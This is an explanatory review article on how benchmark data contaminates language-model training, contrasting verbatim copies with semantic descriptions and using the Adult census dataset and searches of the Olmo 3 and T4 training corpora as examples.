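# Verbatim and Semantic Contamination of Benchmark Datasets in Language Models

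## Two ways a benchmark can reach a model

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items that researchers use to score and compare models. For a language model, a program that learns from very large amounts of text, the items may be exam questions, programming problems or table rows, and the score is usually the share of items it answers correctly. Benchmark contamination occurs when a model's training data includes the benchmark, or information about it, so that the model's score becomes a poor measure of its performance on unseen data. Syntactic (or verbatim) contamination comes from exact or near-exact copies of the benchmark's material. Semantic contamination comes from text that conveys the benchmark's content or patterns without copying it, such as a summary or a reported finding.

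A benchmark score is meant to describe how a model performs on unseen items, because its users will bring it cases that nobody has answered yet. Researchers therefore split a dataset into training and test parts. *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) traces the use of benchmark datasets to the late 1980s, when the UCI Machine Learning Repository began to supply datasets that were already split. The split works for a small statistical model, which learns only from the rows a researcher gives it. A language model, however, has trained on a large part of the public web by the time anyone tests it, and that text may include the test rows. If it does, the score reflects both skill and prior exposure, in unknown proportions.

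Many researchers do not check for contamination. *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (2026) examined five papers on language models for tables and found that all five relied on public datasets, which were almost certainly in the training data, and that none included a contamination analysis.

### From web page to training data

Developers of commercial models seldom disclose their training data. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, describes in full how the model's training data was assembled. The developers began with 252.6 billion documents from 104 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Filters for spam, length, repetition and language cut these to 38.8 billion. Removing exact copies left 12.8 billion, removing near-copies left 9.8 billion, and removing repeated passages left 9.7 billion. The developers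 drew the final mix from this pool and several smaller ones. By volume of text, it is 76% web pages, about 14% academic PDFs and about 7% code from GitHub. Mathematical pages, research papers and Wikipedia make up the rest.

A benchmark can enter such a collection without anyone choosing it, because any page that passes the filters is included. Olmo 3's developers filtered out web pages with too many symbols or too few letters, and PDFs that were more than 30% tables or more than 20% numbers. A bare file of records therefore probably passes less often than an article that discusses the same records in sentences.

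Removing duplicates also offers less protection than one would expect from the numbers. The last pass looked for repeated passages of 500 bytes or more. A row of a typical table is much shorter, so the same row can survive on many differently worded pages. Olmo 3 was also trained, in a second, shorter stage, on synthetic question-and-answer text, including sets derived from Reddit and Wikipedia, so information about a benchmark could reach a model in words that no web page contains.

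### The Adult dataset

In a tabular dataset, each row, or record, describes one case, and each column holds one kind of information, labelled with a feature name. A model must predict one column, the target, from the others. Such tables usually circulate as CSV files, which are plain text with commas between the values. Bordt, Nori and colleagues (2024) point out in *Elephants Never Forget* that these files may therefore end up in training data like any other text document.

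The Adult dataset, a table of Americans and their incomes, is among the most popular examples. Barry Becker extracted it from 1994 US census data. It has 48,842 records with 14 features (UCI Machine Learning Repository, *Adult*, 1996), and the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Only 11,687 of the people in the dataset do, so a model that always answered "no" would score 76%.

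The first record in the file reads as follows.

| Feature name | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| age | 39 | Age in years |
| workclass | State-gov | Works for a state government |
| fnlwgt | 77516 | Weight of this record in the census survey |
| education | Bachelors | Highest level of education |
| education-num | 13 | The same level as a number |
| marital-status | Never-married | Marital status |
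| occupation | Adm-clerical | Administrative or clerical work |
| relationship | Not-in-family | Position in the household |
| race | White | Race |
| sex | Male | Sex |
| capital-gain | 2174 | Gains on investments, in dollars |
| capital-loss | 0 | Losses on investments, in dollars |
| hours-per-week | 40 | Working hours |
| native-country | United-States | Country of origin |
| income (target) | <=50K | Earns $50,000 or less |

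To test a language model on such a record, Bordt and colleagues write out each feature name with its value, leave the income blank and ask the model to fill it in. They put twenty solved examples first to show the model the task.

### Copies and descriptions

The first version of *When Large Language Models Know the Table* (Silvestri, Veglianti and colleagues, October 2025) paired the terms syntactic and semantic contamination. In its definition, syntactic contamination comes from training on copied entries, tables or documentation, and it leads to memorisation, so the model can reproduce the text word for word. Semantic contamination comes from training on descriptions, summaries or statements derived from the data. It leads to what the paper calls "spurious familiarity", in which the model answers as if it knew the data although it cannot recall the records. *Excess Separability* (2026)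 instead treats copies, paraphrases, source documents and discussions of a benchmark as four routes that inflate scores by different mechanisms. The claim that each kind of exposure has its own effect is a hypothesis that has to be tested.

Adult provides examples of both kinds. The record in the table above appears with identical values in *Assignment #1 (demo). Exploratory data analysis with Pandas*, a programming exercise, and in a tutorial for TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library. Both display the opening rows of the file with a standard command, `head()`. Bordt, Nori and Caruana (2024), in *Elephants Never Forget*, an earlier paper with the same main title, suggest that this habit explains why language models reproduce the first rows of public tables more readily than rows from the middle, since web searches often find the first rows but not random ones.

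Training on either tutorial is syntactic contamination. At test time a model that had stored the record could write "<=50K" after "United-States" without weighing the man's age, job or schooling at all. It could also supply the number 77516, which nobody could work out from the other values. The help is exact, but it extends to one record only. (This particular record belongs to the 32,561 rows of the original training part, so a researcher who kept to the official split would never test on it. The file with the 16,281 test rows sits beside it on the same download page.)

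Silvestri and colleagues also count a copy of the documentation page as syntactic contamination. The page lists the columns and their possible values, such as the fourteen occupations from "Tech-support" to "Armed-Forces". A model that had memorised this page could name the columns and might recognise a prompt as coming from Adult. When Bordt and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-4 for the possible occupations, it listed them correctly. But the page contains no records of individual people or their incomes, so reciting it perfectly would not answer a single test item.

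For semantic contamination, Silvestri and colleagues give the example of a statement about men in technology jobs in Adult, which would indicate who tends to earn more than $50,000. *First look at our dataset*, a tutorial from the French research institute Inria, goes further by plotting age against working hours and deriving rules by hand. People under 27 have low incomes, and so, with a few exceptions, do older people who work fewer than 40 hours a week. Incomes are mixed among people above both limits.

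Suppose a model had learned these rules and nothing else about the table. The second record in the file describes a married executive of 50 with a degree, who works 13 hours a week. The rules correctly give a low income, even though the job title suggests a high one. They give no answer for the first record, because a man of 39 who works exactly 40 hours falls on the boundary. So a description can raise a model's score across thousands of records it has never seen, while leaving it unsure about any one of them.

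A model might have learned much of this without Adult. Anyone familiar with American working life would expect young part-time workers to earn little, and such world knowledge is not contamination. Other facts are more specific to the dataset. Ding and colleagues report that $50,000 was the 76th percentile of US individual income in 1994 and the 89th percentile among women, so almost all the women in the dataset fall below that threshold. A model trained only on present-day salaries would probably guess "more than $50,000" too often. A model trained on text that included these percentiles could guess that no woman earned more than $50,000 and be right most of the time.

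Web pages often expose a model to a benchmark in both ways at once. *Assignment #1 (demo). Exploratory data analysis with Pandas. Solution*, the published answers to the programming exercise, shows the first records and, a few lines later, statistics computed from the full file: 21,790 men, 10,771 women, and an average age of 36.9 for the women. Inria's tutorial also shows records above its rules. If a model trained on such a page later does well on Adult, it is impossible to tell from the score alone which part of the page helped.

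### Contamination is not the same as memorisation

Asking a model to recite the benchmark is an unreliable test for contamination, because recitation and a misleading score can each occur without the other.

GPT-4 appears to have been contaminated with the Adult dataset, though it recited little of it. Bordt and colleagues found that the model could continue the opening rows of the file but failed when they started from a random position. It could still supply the feature names and values, and it reproduced statistical relations between the columns. Someone who tested it only on rows from the middle of the file might have concluded that it had not been trained on the dataset. A failed attempt is also weak evidence against memorization because, as Bordt and colleagues acknowledge, a model may have stored text that their prompts do not elicit.

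The reverse happened with Diabetes, a public table of medical records. GPT-4 could complete random rows of the table word for word, but when Bordt and colleagues asked it to predict the diagnosis, it was right only 74% of the time. Logistic regression, a simple statistical method, reached 78% without access to the test answers. GPT-4 was not simply looking up the stored answers, or it would have scored close to 100%, but the comparison cannot show what it would have scored without the exposure.

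In *Data Contamination* (2022), Magar and Schwartz separated memorisation from exploitation by experiment. They placed labelled test examples in a language model's training text and kept comparable examples out of it. They defined memorisation as the model's advantage on the seen examples when it fills in a missing label as a piece of text, and exploitation as its advantage on those examples when it performs the actual task. Memorisation did not guarantee exploitation, and the position of the examples in the training text and the learning rate (how strongly each example changes the model) affected both. According to *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026), which summarises this line of work, larger models and more repetitions increased exploitation.

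Whether stored but unused test items should count as contamination depends partly on the definition, and Cheng, Chang and Wu (2025) note in *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* that the field has no unified definition. Some of the researchers they survey count overlap as contamination only if it improves performance. Silvestri and colleagues take the opposite view in a later version of their paper, arguing that the main harm is that nobody can any longer assume the items were unseen, whether or not the score has changed. This stricter view has a practical advantage for someone deciding whether to trust a published score, because outsiders can seldom measure how much exposure has changed it.

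### Why public tables suit the question

Old public tables offer plenty of both kinds of exposure. Adult has been online since 1996, and the UCI Machine Learning Repository also lists it as *Census Income* (1996). The data-science sites Kaggle and OpenML host more copies. Some copies reorder the rows or omit a column, as Inria's does with fnlwgt, but the remaining values in each person's record are the same. The dataset is also widely discussed. By 2021, Ding and colleagues had counted more than 300 papers that used it in algorithmic fairness alone, and two widely used fairness toolkits included it as a standard example.

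Adult also makes recitation fairly easy to recognise. Its rows are in random order, so a model cannot infer the next person from the previous ones, and its fnlwgt values are nearly unique and largely unrelated to the other columns. A model that supplies the right fnlwgt value for record after record must therefore have stored them. Bordt and colleagues chose the dataset for their experiments partly for these reasons.

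Tables help separate the two kinds of contamination mainly because a researcher can change a table's wording without changing the problem, whereas rewriting an exam question may make it easier or harder. Bordt and colleagues could write "USA" for "United-States", spell out abbreviated feature names and alter digits that don't affect the answer. The man in the first record of the Adult dataset would still be a 39-year-old clerical worker with a degree and an income of no more than $50,000. The prompt would no longer match a memorized line of text, but a model that relied on a description of who earns what could still apply it.

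## Where the line is drawn and what each kind predicts

"Syntactic" and "semantic" have no settled definitions in research on contamination. What one paper calls semantic contamination, another may call syntactic, and a third may not count as contamination at all. Testing whether the two kinds have different effects requires a clear rule for which cases belong to each.

### The main classifications

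Xu, Guan and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmark Data Contamination of Large Language Models*, distinguish four levels of contamination. At the semantic level, the training text covers the same topic as the benchmark or comes from the same source. At the information level, it contains facts about the benchmark, such as how often each answer occurs. At the data level, it contains the test items without their answers, and at the label level, it contains the items with their answers. For the Adult dataset, an article about American incomes would be at the semantic level, and a page stating that 76% of the people in the dataset earn no more than $50,000 would be at the information level. A row without the income would be at the data level, and a complete row would be at the label level. According to Xu and colleagues, each level is more severe than the one before it, but also easier to detect.

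In *DCR* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2025), a paper on estimating the risk of contamination, some of the same researchers express the levels as formulas. If *d* is a piece of training text and *b* a benchmark item, semantic contamination occurs when

Sim(*d*, *b*) ≥ θ,

which means that the similarity in meaning between the two reaches a chosen threshold. At the information level, a fact about the benchmark takes the place of *b*. The data level requires similarity to an actual test item, and the label level also requires that the answers match. These formulas look more exact than they are, because the result depends on how one measures similarity and where one sets the threshold. In practice the researchers put questions to the model and, by default, a person decides whether each answer suggests contamination.

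The Contamination Transparency Card, a form that Nourbakhsh and colleagues proposed in 2026 for documenting benchmarks, instead classifies contamination by how closely the training text resembles the test item. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) describes its four tiers. The exact tier covers verbatim and near-verbatim copies. The syntactic tier covers items whose surface form has changed, for example through paraphrase or shuffling, and the semantic tier covers translated or reformulated items. The task tier covers training data that contains no test item, only the format of the task or the pattern of reasoning it requires.

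Angulo and colleagues themselves classify contamination by asking which remedy fails to stop it.

| Type | What reaches the model | What would prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The test item, in any wording | Withholding the benchmark |
| Derivative | The material from which someone wrote the item | Tracing the sources, or writing items that need several sources at once |
| Temporal | The outcome that the item asks about | Asking only about matters still unresolved at the training cutoff, the date after which nothing entered the training data |
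| Distributional | The pattern that the items share | Altering the items while still testing the same skill, or generating new ones |
| Acquired | The answer, which the model finds during the test | Cutting the model off from the web and from files with answers |

Their main claim is that withholding a benchmark prevents only direct contamination. They give the example of a private medical benchmark based on published case reports. The test questions may never leak, but a model that has trained on the reports can still answer from memory. (Acquired contamination does not involve training, so it falls outside the distinction between copies and descriptions.)

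### One word, several meanings

Terms for a paraphrased test item vary widely. The Card classes it as syntactic contamination, and Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) use "syntactic" the same way in *Recent Advances in Large Language Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination*. In their example, the training data contains an exercise that asks for a Python function to check for prime numbers, and the test contains the same exercise with an opening sentence added. They acknowledge a debate over whether such cases are contamination at all, since it is hard to tell whether a model remembers the exercise or solves it.

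Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, would call the paraphrased item a semantic duplicate. Chai, Yu and Sakuma (2026), in *When Benchmarks Leak*, also place paraphrases at a "semantic level". Angulo and colleagues class the item as direct contamination, along with exact copies. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) groups copies, paraphrases, translations and "derivative discussions" under a single definition.

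Spiesberger and colleagues define a semantic duplicate as an item where learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item. This definition works well for programming exercises, because someone who has learned the method can solve every version of the problem. It fits tables less well, because no method yields the income of a particular clerk in 1994. Knowing a similar clerk's income makes the right answer more likely but does not guarantee it. Results from code benchmarks may therefore not carry over to the Adult dataset.

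Researchers also disagree about where contamination ends. Chai and colleagues include a "domain level", at which the training data contains other items from the same distribution, such as a different part of the same benchmark. By that standard, Adult's official training rows contaminate its test rows, even though the training rows are meant for fitting ordinary statistical models.

The words "syntactic" and "semantic" are also used for a kind of contamination unrelated to benchmarks. In *Sensitivity of Small Language Models to Fine-Tuning Data Contamination*, Scaria, Kennedy and Subramani (2025) fine-tuned 23 small models (trained them further on a chosen set of examples) on answers they had deliberately corrupted. Syntactic corruption reversed the letters or words of an answer, and semantic corruption replaced the answer with an irrelevant or false one. They found the models far more sensitive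 to syntactic corruption. Because this result concerns garbled text, it is not evidence that copies of a benchmark distort scores more than descriptions of it do.

### Hard cases

Angulo and colleagues separate direct from derivative contamination by asking whether withholding the benchmark would have prevented the exposure. They wrote this rule after an audit in which outside coders applied an earlier version of the scheme. They have not yet tested the rule, but it is still useful for cases that the labels handle badly.

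A web page could paraphrase the first record of the Adult dataset by describing an unmarried man of 39 with a bachelor's degree who did clerical work for a state government and earned at most $50,000. If the page's author took these details from the dataset, withholding the dataset would have prevented the contamination. In the terms of Silvestri and colleagues, this is closer to semantic contamination, because the model was not trained on the row itself. But it would help a model in much the same way as a copy, by revealing the answer for one person and little about anyone else.

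Silvestri and colleagues count copied documentation as syntactic contamination, although it gives away no answers. Chen and colleagues list documentation leaks under exact contamination, while Xu and colleagues would probably put them at the information level, with other metadata. Keeping only the test rows private would not normally prevent these leaks, because developers still publish the documentation so that people know what the benchmark's columns mean and can use it.

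The same problem arises with a summary of the whole dataset, such as the average age of the women in Adult. Withholding all the data would have prevented anyone from calculating it, but withholding only the test rows would have made little difference, because statistics from the training rows describe the test rows almost as well. A private test set therefore offers little protection against this form of semantic contamination.

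Summaries also fit poorly into the classifications. The Card's semantic tier requires text to be traceable to a particular item, but an average can't be traced to a single record, such as that of a 39-year-old clerk. Angulo and colleagues classify a summary of a test item as direct contamination, but their criteria conflict for a summary of the entire dataset. Their question about withholding suggests that such a summary is direct contamination, yet it also fits their description of distributional contamination as information about the population the items come from rather than about any single item.

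The source of a dataset exists independently of the benchmark made from it. The census data from which Barry Becker extracted Adult would have been available even if he had never released Adult. Angulo and colleagues call training on such a source derivative contamination, whereas Xu and colleagues include text from the same source in their semantic level. The effect depends on what the source contains. A census file with the same people in it could be as useful as a copy of Adult if the model could match the different codes. In Titanic, another popular table, the task is to predict which of the ship's passengers survived. Its sources include facts about real people, and histories of the sinking would discuss who survived even if no one had made a benchmark of it.

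The last case is a general fact that happens to answer a test item. In *DCR*'s example, a benchmark sentence calls Donald Trump the 47th president of the United States. If a model trained on a report that Kamala Harris lost the 2024 election, *DCR* counts this as semantic contamination. But the news would have reported the result even if the benchmark had been withheld, so most people would call this world knowledge.

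Angulo and colleagues count prior access as contamination only when it lets a model reach its score without the ability the test is supposed to measure. A model can legitimately use its knowledge of an election result in a test of current affairs, but not in a test of forecasting. Similarly, a model should get credit for knowing that young part-time workers earn little if the Adult dataset is meant to test knowledge of incomes, but not if it is meant to test whether a model can learn a pattern from a few examples.

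A definition of contamination that includes familiarity with well-known people and topics can make almost any capable model look contaminated. Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, scored 94.6% on SST-2, a benchmark for classifying film reviews as positive or negative. *DCR*'s correction for contamination lowered the score to 30.7%, well below the 50% that a model would get by guessing. The score fell this far partly because the correction multiplies it by one minus the estimated risk and doesn't account for guessing. *DCR* also states that the adjusted figure is not the model's true accuracy. But if familiarity with a topic raises the estimated risk, the correction penalises knowledge that the model would have had anyway.

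Asking whether a text would exist if the benchmark had been withheld identifies text derived from the benchmark, but it does not distinguish copies from descriptions, because both derive from the benchmark. To predict what a model can do with a text, it is more useful to ask whether the text concerns individual records or the whole dataset.

### Predictions

Three simplified models show what each test could reveal. The first has memorised copies of Adult's records and learned nothing else about the subject. The second has learned only from descriptions of the dataset as a whole. The third was never trained on Adult in any form but has learned how American incomes vary. Real models probably combine all three kinds of knowledge.

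Two of the tests come from Silvestri and colleagues. In the completion task, they hide some of a record's values and offer the model five candidates for each, the true value and four drawn at random from the same column. In the existence task, they show the model five versions of a record, one genuine and four in which random values replace about a fifth of the entries. A model that guesses would be right about 20% of the time on both tasks.

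| Test | Verbatim copies of records | Semantic contamination (descriptions) | World knowledge alone | Semantic contamination and world knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reciting records | Succeeds | Fails | Fails | **Same** |
| Choosing a real record among fakes | Succeeds | Succeeds only if the fakes are implausible | Succeeds only if the fakes are implausible | **Same** |
| Filling in masked values | Succeeds for any value | Better than guessing where a pattern exists | Better than guessing where a pattern exists | **Same**, except for facts peculiar to the dataset |
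| Small changes to digits | Score falls | No change | No change | **Same** |
| Columns renamed with synonyms | Score falls | No change if the model still recognises the dataset | No change | **Same**, with that exception |
| Meaningless codes in place of names and categories | Score falls | Score falls | Score falls | **Same** |
| Untrained items of the same benchmark | No better than guessing | As good as on other items | As good as on other items | **Same** |
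| Comparable unseen datasets | No better than guessing | Score falls where the old patterns no longer hold | No change if the difficulty is equal | Different |

Most of these tests can help tell copies from the other two kinds of knowledge, but only the last clearly separates semantic contamination from world knowledge.

The completion task shows why it matters to state predictions in advance. Silvestri and colleagues introduced it as an indicator of syntactic contamination. When their models did well at completion for some datasets but failed the existence task, they interpreted the success as a sign of semantic contamination instead. But world knowledge could also explain that success. A model given "Husband" in the relationship column can infer that the man is married without any exposure to the Adult dataset. Only correctly completing an arbitrary value, such as the census weight fnlwgt,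 would clearly indicate a memorised record.

Success on the existence task is also ambiguous. If a fake record describes a husband who has never married, any of the three models, except perhaps the first, could reject it as implausible. But a model would need to remember the original record to reject a fake that only changes the occupation from clerical worker to salesman.

The prediction about copies is less certain for changed digits than the table suggests. A model that has memorised the first record might still recognise it after someone changes 77516 to 77519, because the rest of the line is the same. A stable score is therefore only weak evidence against memorisation, and larger changes make a better test.

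Renaming "occupation" to "job" changes the wording but keeps the meaning. Silvestri and colleagues instead removed the meaning by replacing categories with symbols such as c01 and c02. They interpret a drop in performance as reliance on semantic contamination, but a model with only world knowledge would also do worse, because the symbols don't indicate which category is a clerical job.

Replacing words with synonyms might reveal semantic contamination in one case, when the model has to recognise the dataset before it can use what it has learned about it. *DCR* describes a hypothetical example with ArSen, a collection of Arabic posts in which 70% of the labels are neutral. A model that had seen this figure in training might answer "neutral" more often when it recognised ArSen. If new wording hid the dataset's identity without changing the task, this bias should disappear, while ordinary knowledge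 of Arabic would help as much as before.

A model that stores copies of test items often learns from them too, although the row on untrained items assumes it does not. A model trained on thousands of Adult's records, for example, may also have learned that part-time workers earn little. Spiesberger and colleagues found that training on exact copies and training on semantic duplicates both improved scores on untrained items of the same benchmark but not on related benchmarks, a pattern they call shallow generalisation. In *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models*, Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley (2024) likewise report that training GPT-2 Large, an older and much smaller model, on other text from the same domain often helped as much as training it on the test data. A model with any of the three kinds of knowledge could therefore score well on untrained records.

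One way to distinguish semantic contamination from world knowledge is to test the model on facts in the Adult dataset that would surprise a well-informed person, such as how few of the women in it earned more than $50,000. This test is imperfect because a model may know about wages in 1994 from other sources.

The other way is to compare Adult with an income table released after the training cutoff. A lower score on the new table would suggest contamination only if the two tables were equally difficult. For instance, if half the people in the new table earned more than the threshold, always answering "no" would score only 50% there, against 76% on Adult. Fitting a simple statistical method to the training part of each table can check for this. If its score falls as much as the language model's, the new table is probably just harder.

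Some of what a model learned from descriptions of Adult may also hold in the new table. For example, the rule that young part-time workers have low incomes would raise both scores, so it would not count as contamination in the comparison, even if the model had learned it from a tutorial about Adult. That seems right if a benchmark is meant to predict performance on unseen data, because a rule that works on unseen data does not make the prediction worse.

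## What searches of training data find

The most direct way to learn whether a model was trained on a benchmark is to search its training data. Outsiders can do this only for the few models whose developers publish that data, such as Olmo 3 and Tabula-8B (a language model for tables).

### How a search works

Most developers search for matching wording. An n-gram search checks how many of a test item's runs of *n* consecutive words or characters (n-grams) also occur in the training data. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, used every run of 50 characters that begins at the start of a word. They classed an item as clean if fewer than 20% of its runs occurred in the data, dirty if at least 80% did, and suspicious in between. They first built an index of the 46 terabytes of text that gives the positions of any string, so counting a string's occurrences takes seconds.

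One search of training data found non-trivial contamination in 12 of 24 widely used benchmarks. The rate reached 40% for SQuAD, a reading comprehension test. For such tests, however, the search was for the passage rather than the question, and SQuAD's passages come from Wikipedia. A match may therefore mean only that the training data includes the Wikipedia article.

Small changes in layout can make this kind of search miss a copy. The first record in the Adult file is 127 characters long and yields eight runs of 50 characters. Three of them include the census weight, so a copy without that column would match on the other five and count as suspicious. A copy without spaces after the commas would match on none and count as clean, although it contains every value.

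An embedding search compares meaning instead. A separate model converts each text into an embedding, a long list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual measure of how close two lists *a* and *b* are is their cosine similarity:

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the lists number by number and adds up the products, and the bottom corrects for the size of the numbers. The result is 1 for two lists that point in the same direction and close to 0 for unrelated ones.

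A high similarity score may reflect a shared topic rather than a shared question. According to the *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025), cybersecurity texts tend to score high against each other by default, which can inflate estimates of contamination. The problem would probably be worse for tables, because two records from the Adult dataset written out with their feature names share most of their text even if they describe very different people.

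Some developers therefore use a language model to judge whether the two texts in each similar pair are equivalent. *IronLLM* (2026), which describes a family of small models for robots and similar devices, did this only for the fine-tuning data. It retrieved pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.8, had a language model check them and then used manual inspection. It counted a training example as contaminated only if the example matched a benchmark item in both its meaning and what it tested. For the pretraining data, it relied on overlapping 5-grams.

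### What a match can show

A match shows that a text was in the training data, but finding no match is weaker evidence that it was absent, because a search can miss text it isn't designed to recognise. *FLUX* (2026) screened about 62 million documents for a training dataset against nine benchmarks, removed the 243 it flagged, and described the rest as free of contamination. Its tool looks only for exact and near-exact wording, so paraphrases and descriptions of benchmark material could have remained.

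Developers can also miss contamination they introduced themselves. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes a dataset that was supposed to contain paraphrases of the training parts of 25 benchmarks but also included items derived from GPQA, a set of difficult science questions that the developers used for testing. They had tracked the model's scores during this stage of training and seen no suspicious jump. No one noticed the problem until other people inspected the published data. The developers now check each dataset against a list of permitted parts and screen the final mixture for overlapping n-grams. The list should help more than the screening, since n-grams are a poor way to find paraphrases.

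A match also does not show that the score changed. Gardner and colleagues made Tabula-8B by fine-tuning Meta's Llama 3 on T4, a collection of about four million tables from Common Crawl and GitHub. In *Large Scale Transfer Learning for Tabular Data via Language Modeling* (2024), they report that contamination had no impact on their overall findings, although up to a third of their benchmark tables might occur in T4. Accuracy was lower on those tables for every model they compared, including XGBoost, a statistical method that learns only from the rows it is given for each task. These tables were probably harder, in which case the lower accuracy is not evidence that contamination was harmless.

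### Test tables in T4

Gorla and Puduppully looked at T4 more closely in *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models*. They concentrated on the ten datasets, out of 165 from Kaggle, where Tabula-8B had scored highest. Ordinary n-gram matching works badly on tables because copies of the same table can have different column names and put the rows or columns in a different order. They therefore searched for distinctive names and for combinations of values unlikely to occur together by chance.

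One of the ten datasets describes 753 American women, and the task is to predict whether each was in the labour force. T4 contained all 753 rows with their answers. Its copy used slightly different column names, such as "k618" instead of "kids618" for the number of older children, and gave the answers as "yes" and "no" instead of 1 and 0. Tabula-8B scored 99.6% on the task.

The copies are clearly syntactic contamination, but they may not explain the score. The test rows state how many hours each woman worked. In the two examples that Gorla and Puduppully print, a woman in the labour force worked 1,640 hours and a woman outside it worked none. A model could probably get most of the rows right by checking whether the hours were zero.

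The same difficulty arises with the five datasets of stock and Bitcoin prices among the top ten. The task is to predict which of four ranges contains the day's closing price. Gorla and Puduppully found test rows from all five in T4, with the closing price included. The Bitcoin row for 27 May 2019 appeared in three parts of the collection. But each test row also gives an "adjusted" closing price, which is usually the same number, so a model can often get the answer from the question itself.

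To estimate how much T4 had contributed, Gorla and Puduppully fine-tuned the same Llama model on general instructions without tables and called the result Alpaca. They made a second version, Alpaca+Q, by adding 10,000 examples of questions whose answers are numerical ranges. Tabula-8B beat Alpaca+Q by an average of 17.9 percentage points on 12 stock and financial datasets. The two were level on 14 other datasets with the same type of question.

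Gorla and Puduppully attribute the gap to contamination, which is plausible because both models could have copied the adjusted price. But T4 contains many price tables, and Tabula-8B may have learned from them that the adjusted and closing prices usually agree, then applied this to rows it had never seen.

The task in the Pokémon dataset is to predict each character's type, such as water or fire. Gorla and Puduppully searched T4 only for the 98 characters that Alpaca got wrong, and found all of them there with the right type. This would be stronger evidence if they had also searched for the characters that Alpaca got right. If those were in T4 too, being in T4 would not explain why Alpaca failed on some characters and not others. Alpaca+Q scored 96.8% without training on T4, against 99.0% for Tabula-8B, so most of the knowledge must have come from elsewhere.

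### The Peloton task

The Peloton dataset records workouts on exercise equipment, and the task is to name the weekday of each workout from its date and other details. Tabula-8B scored 99.4%. Gorla and Puduppully searched T4 for the workouts' identifiers, timestamps and instructors and found no matching records. They then searched for one test date, 30 November 2021, together with the word "Tuesday", and found 844 rows in unrelated tables, including 637 from power grid monitoring, 91 from bus schedules and one from a list of prayer times. They call this "task leakage" because a model could recall the weekday from such rows instead of working it out.

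It is doubtful that this should count as contamination. The rows neither copy nor describe the benchmark, and all 844 would remain if the Peloton data had been withheld, since the date fell on a Tuesday regardless. Under the criterion of Angulo and colleagues, the rows would still matter if the task were meant to measure calendar arithmetic, because a model could then succeed without that skill. But if the task is meant to show that a model can predict one column from the others, knowing the calendar is a legitimate way to do it. The main problem is that a high score on such a task is weak evidence of how well the model would predict anything less fixed than a weekday.

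The other models' results suggest that T4 was not essential either. The original Llama model scored 0.6%, and Alpaca scored 21.2%, which is what a model would score by always naming the most common weekday. Alpaca+Q reached 94.2%, although it had never trained on T4 and its extra examples were about numerical ranges. Llama therefore seems to have already had most of the knowledge it needed, and to have lacked practice with the format.

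This does not show whether the models recall weekdays or calculate them, because Llama's original training data probably also contained many dated records. Dates in the distant future would be a better test, because few tables pair them with a weekday.

### Semantic duplicates in Olmo 3's data

Spiesberger and colleagues ran the largest search for reworded test items, examining about 260 gigabytes of Olmo 3's training data, including a random 1% of the pretraining data and all the data from the later stages that turned the model into an assistant. They looked for items from four benchmarks: MBPP (basic Python exercises), CodeForces (programming competition problems), ZebraLogic (logic puzzles), and MuSR, from which they used murder mysteries.

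They first used embeddings to find the training texts closest to each test item. For the two programming benchmarks, they then took 100 close matches per item from each of five training datasets and had Google's Gemini 3 Flash judge whether each match was a semantic duplicate. Their definition is broad, so a duplicate can look quite different from the test problem.

The researchers labelled 190 pairs themselves to test the judge, which recognised at least 96% of the pairs that stated the same task. When the test problem was a special case of the training problem, it missed 30.4% of the pairs for CodeForces and 16.5% for MBPP. It wrongly accepted at most 5.5% of the pairs that were not duplicates. A stronger model, Gemini 3 Pro, then rechecked every pair that the judge had accepted.

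Spiesberger and colleagues found at least one semantic duplicate for 75.9% of the CodeForces problems and for every MBPP problem. They found none for MuSR, but they did not search 99% of the pretraining text.

They describe their figures as lower bounds, because they searched only part of the data and the judge produced more false negatives than false positives. But false positives matter more than their 5.5% rate suggests, since a single one is enough to make a test item look contaminated. The judge accepted 4.5% of the unrelated MBPP pairs in the validation sample. At that rate, 100 unrelated pairs would produce at least one false match 99% of the time, if the errors were independent.

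The recheck should have removed many of these errors, and the MBPP result does not depend on them. When Spiesberger and colleagues looked only at the closest match, about 90% of the MBPP problems had a duplicate, compared with 28.4% of the CodeForces problems. The CodeForces result therefore depends much more on how many pairs they checked.

ZebraLogic was a simpler case. The data for reinforcement learning, the last stage of Olmo 3's training, contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test set. An n-gram search would have found these copies, so the problem was presumably that nobody had run one on this dataset for this benchmark. Olmo 3's developers have since corrected the error. The model's score on ZebraLogic had risen from 28.4% to 32.9% during this stage, and Spiesberger and colleagues think the copies were the likely reason. The rest of the training in that stage could also have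 helped, however, and the search cannot separate the two. (They later fine-tuned Olmo 3 on planted duplicates to measure the effect directly.)

### Why standard filters miss them

Olmo 3's developers had tried to remove test items from the training data. To see why so many duplicates remained, Spiesberger and colleagues tested the duplicates they had found against filters that several developers have described and some standard alternatives. The table shows the percentage of duplicate pairs that each filter would have removed.

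| Filter | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (full procedure) | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| GPT-4 (matching 50 characters) | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| GPT-3 (matching 13-grams) | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| Olmo 3 (full procedure) | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Near-copy detection with 13-grams | 0.09% | 0.00% |
| Detection of copied code | Not run | 0.21% |
| Embeddings designed for code | Not run | 0.20% |
| All combined | 10.87% | 0.57% |

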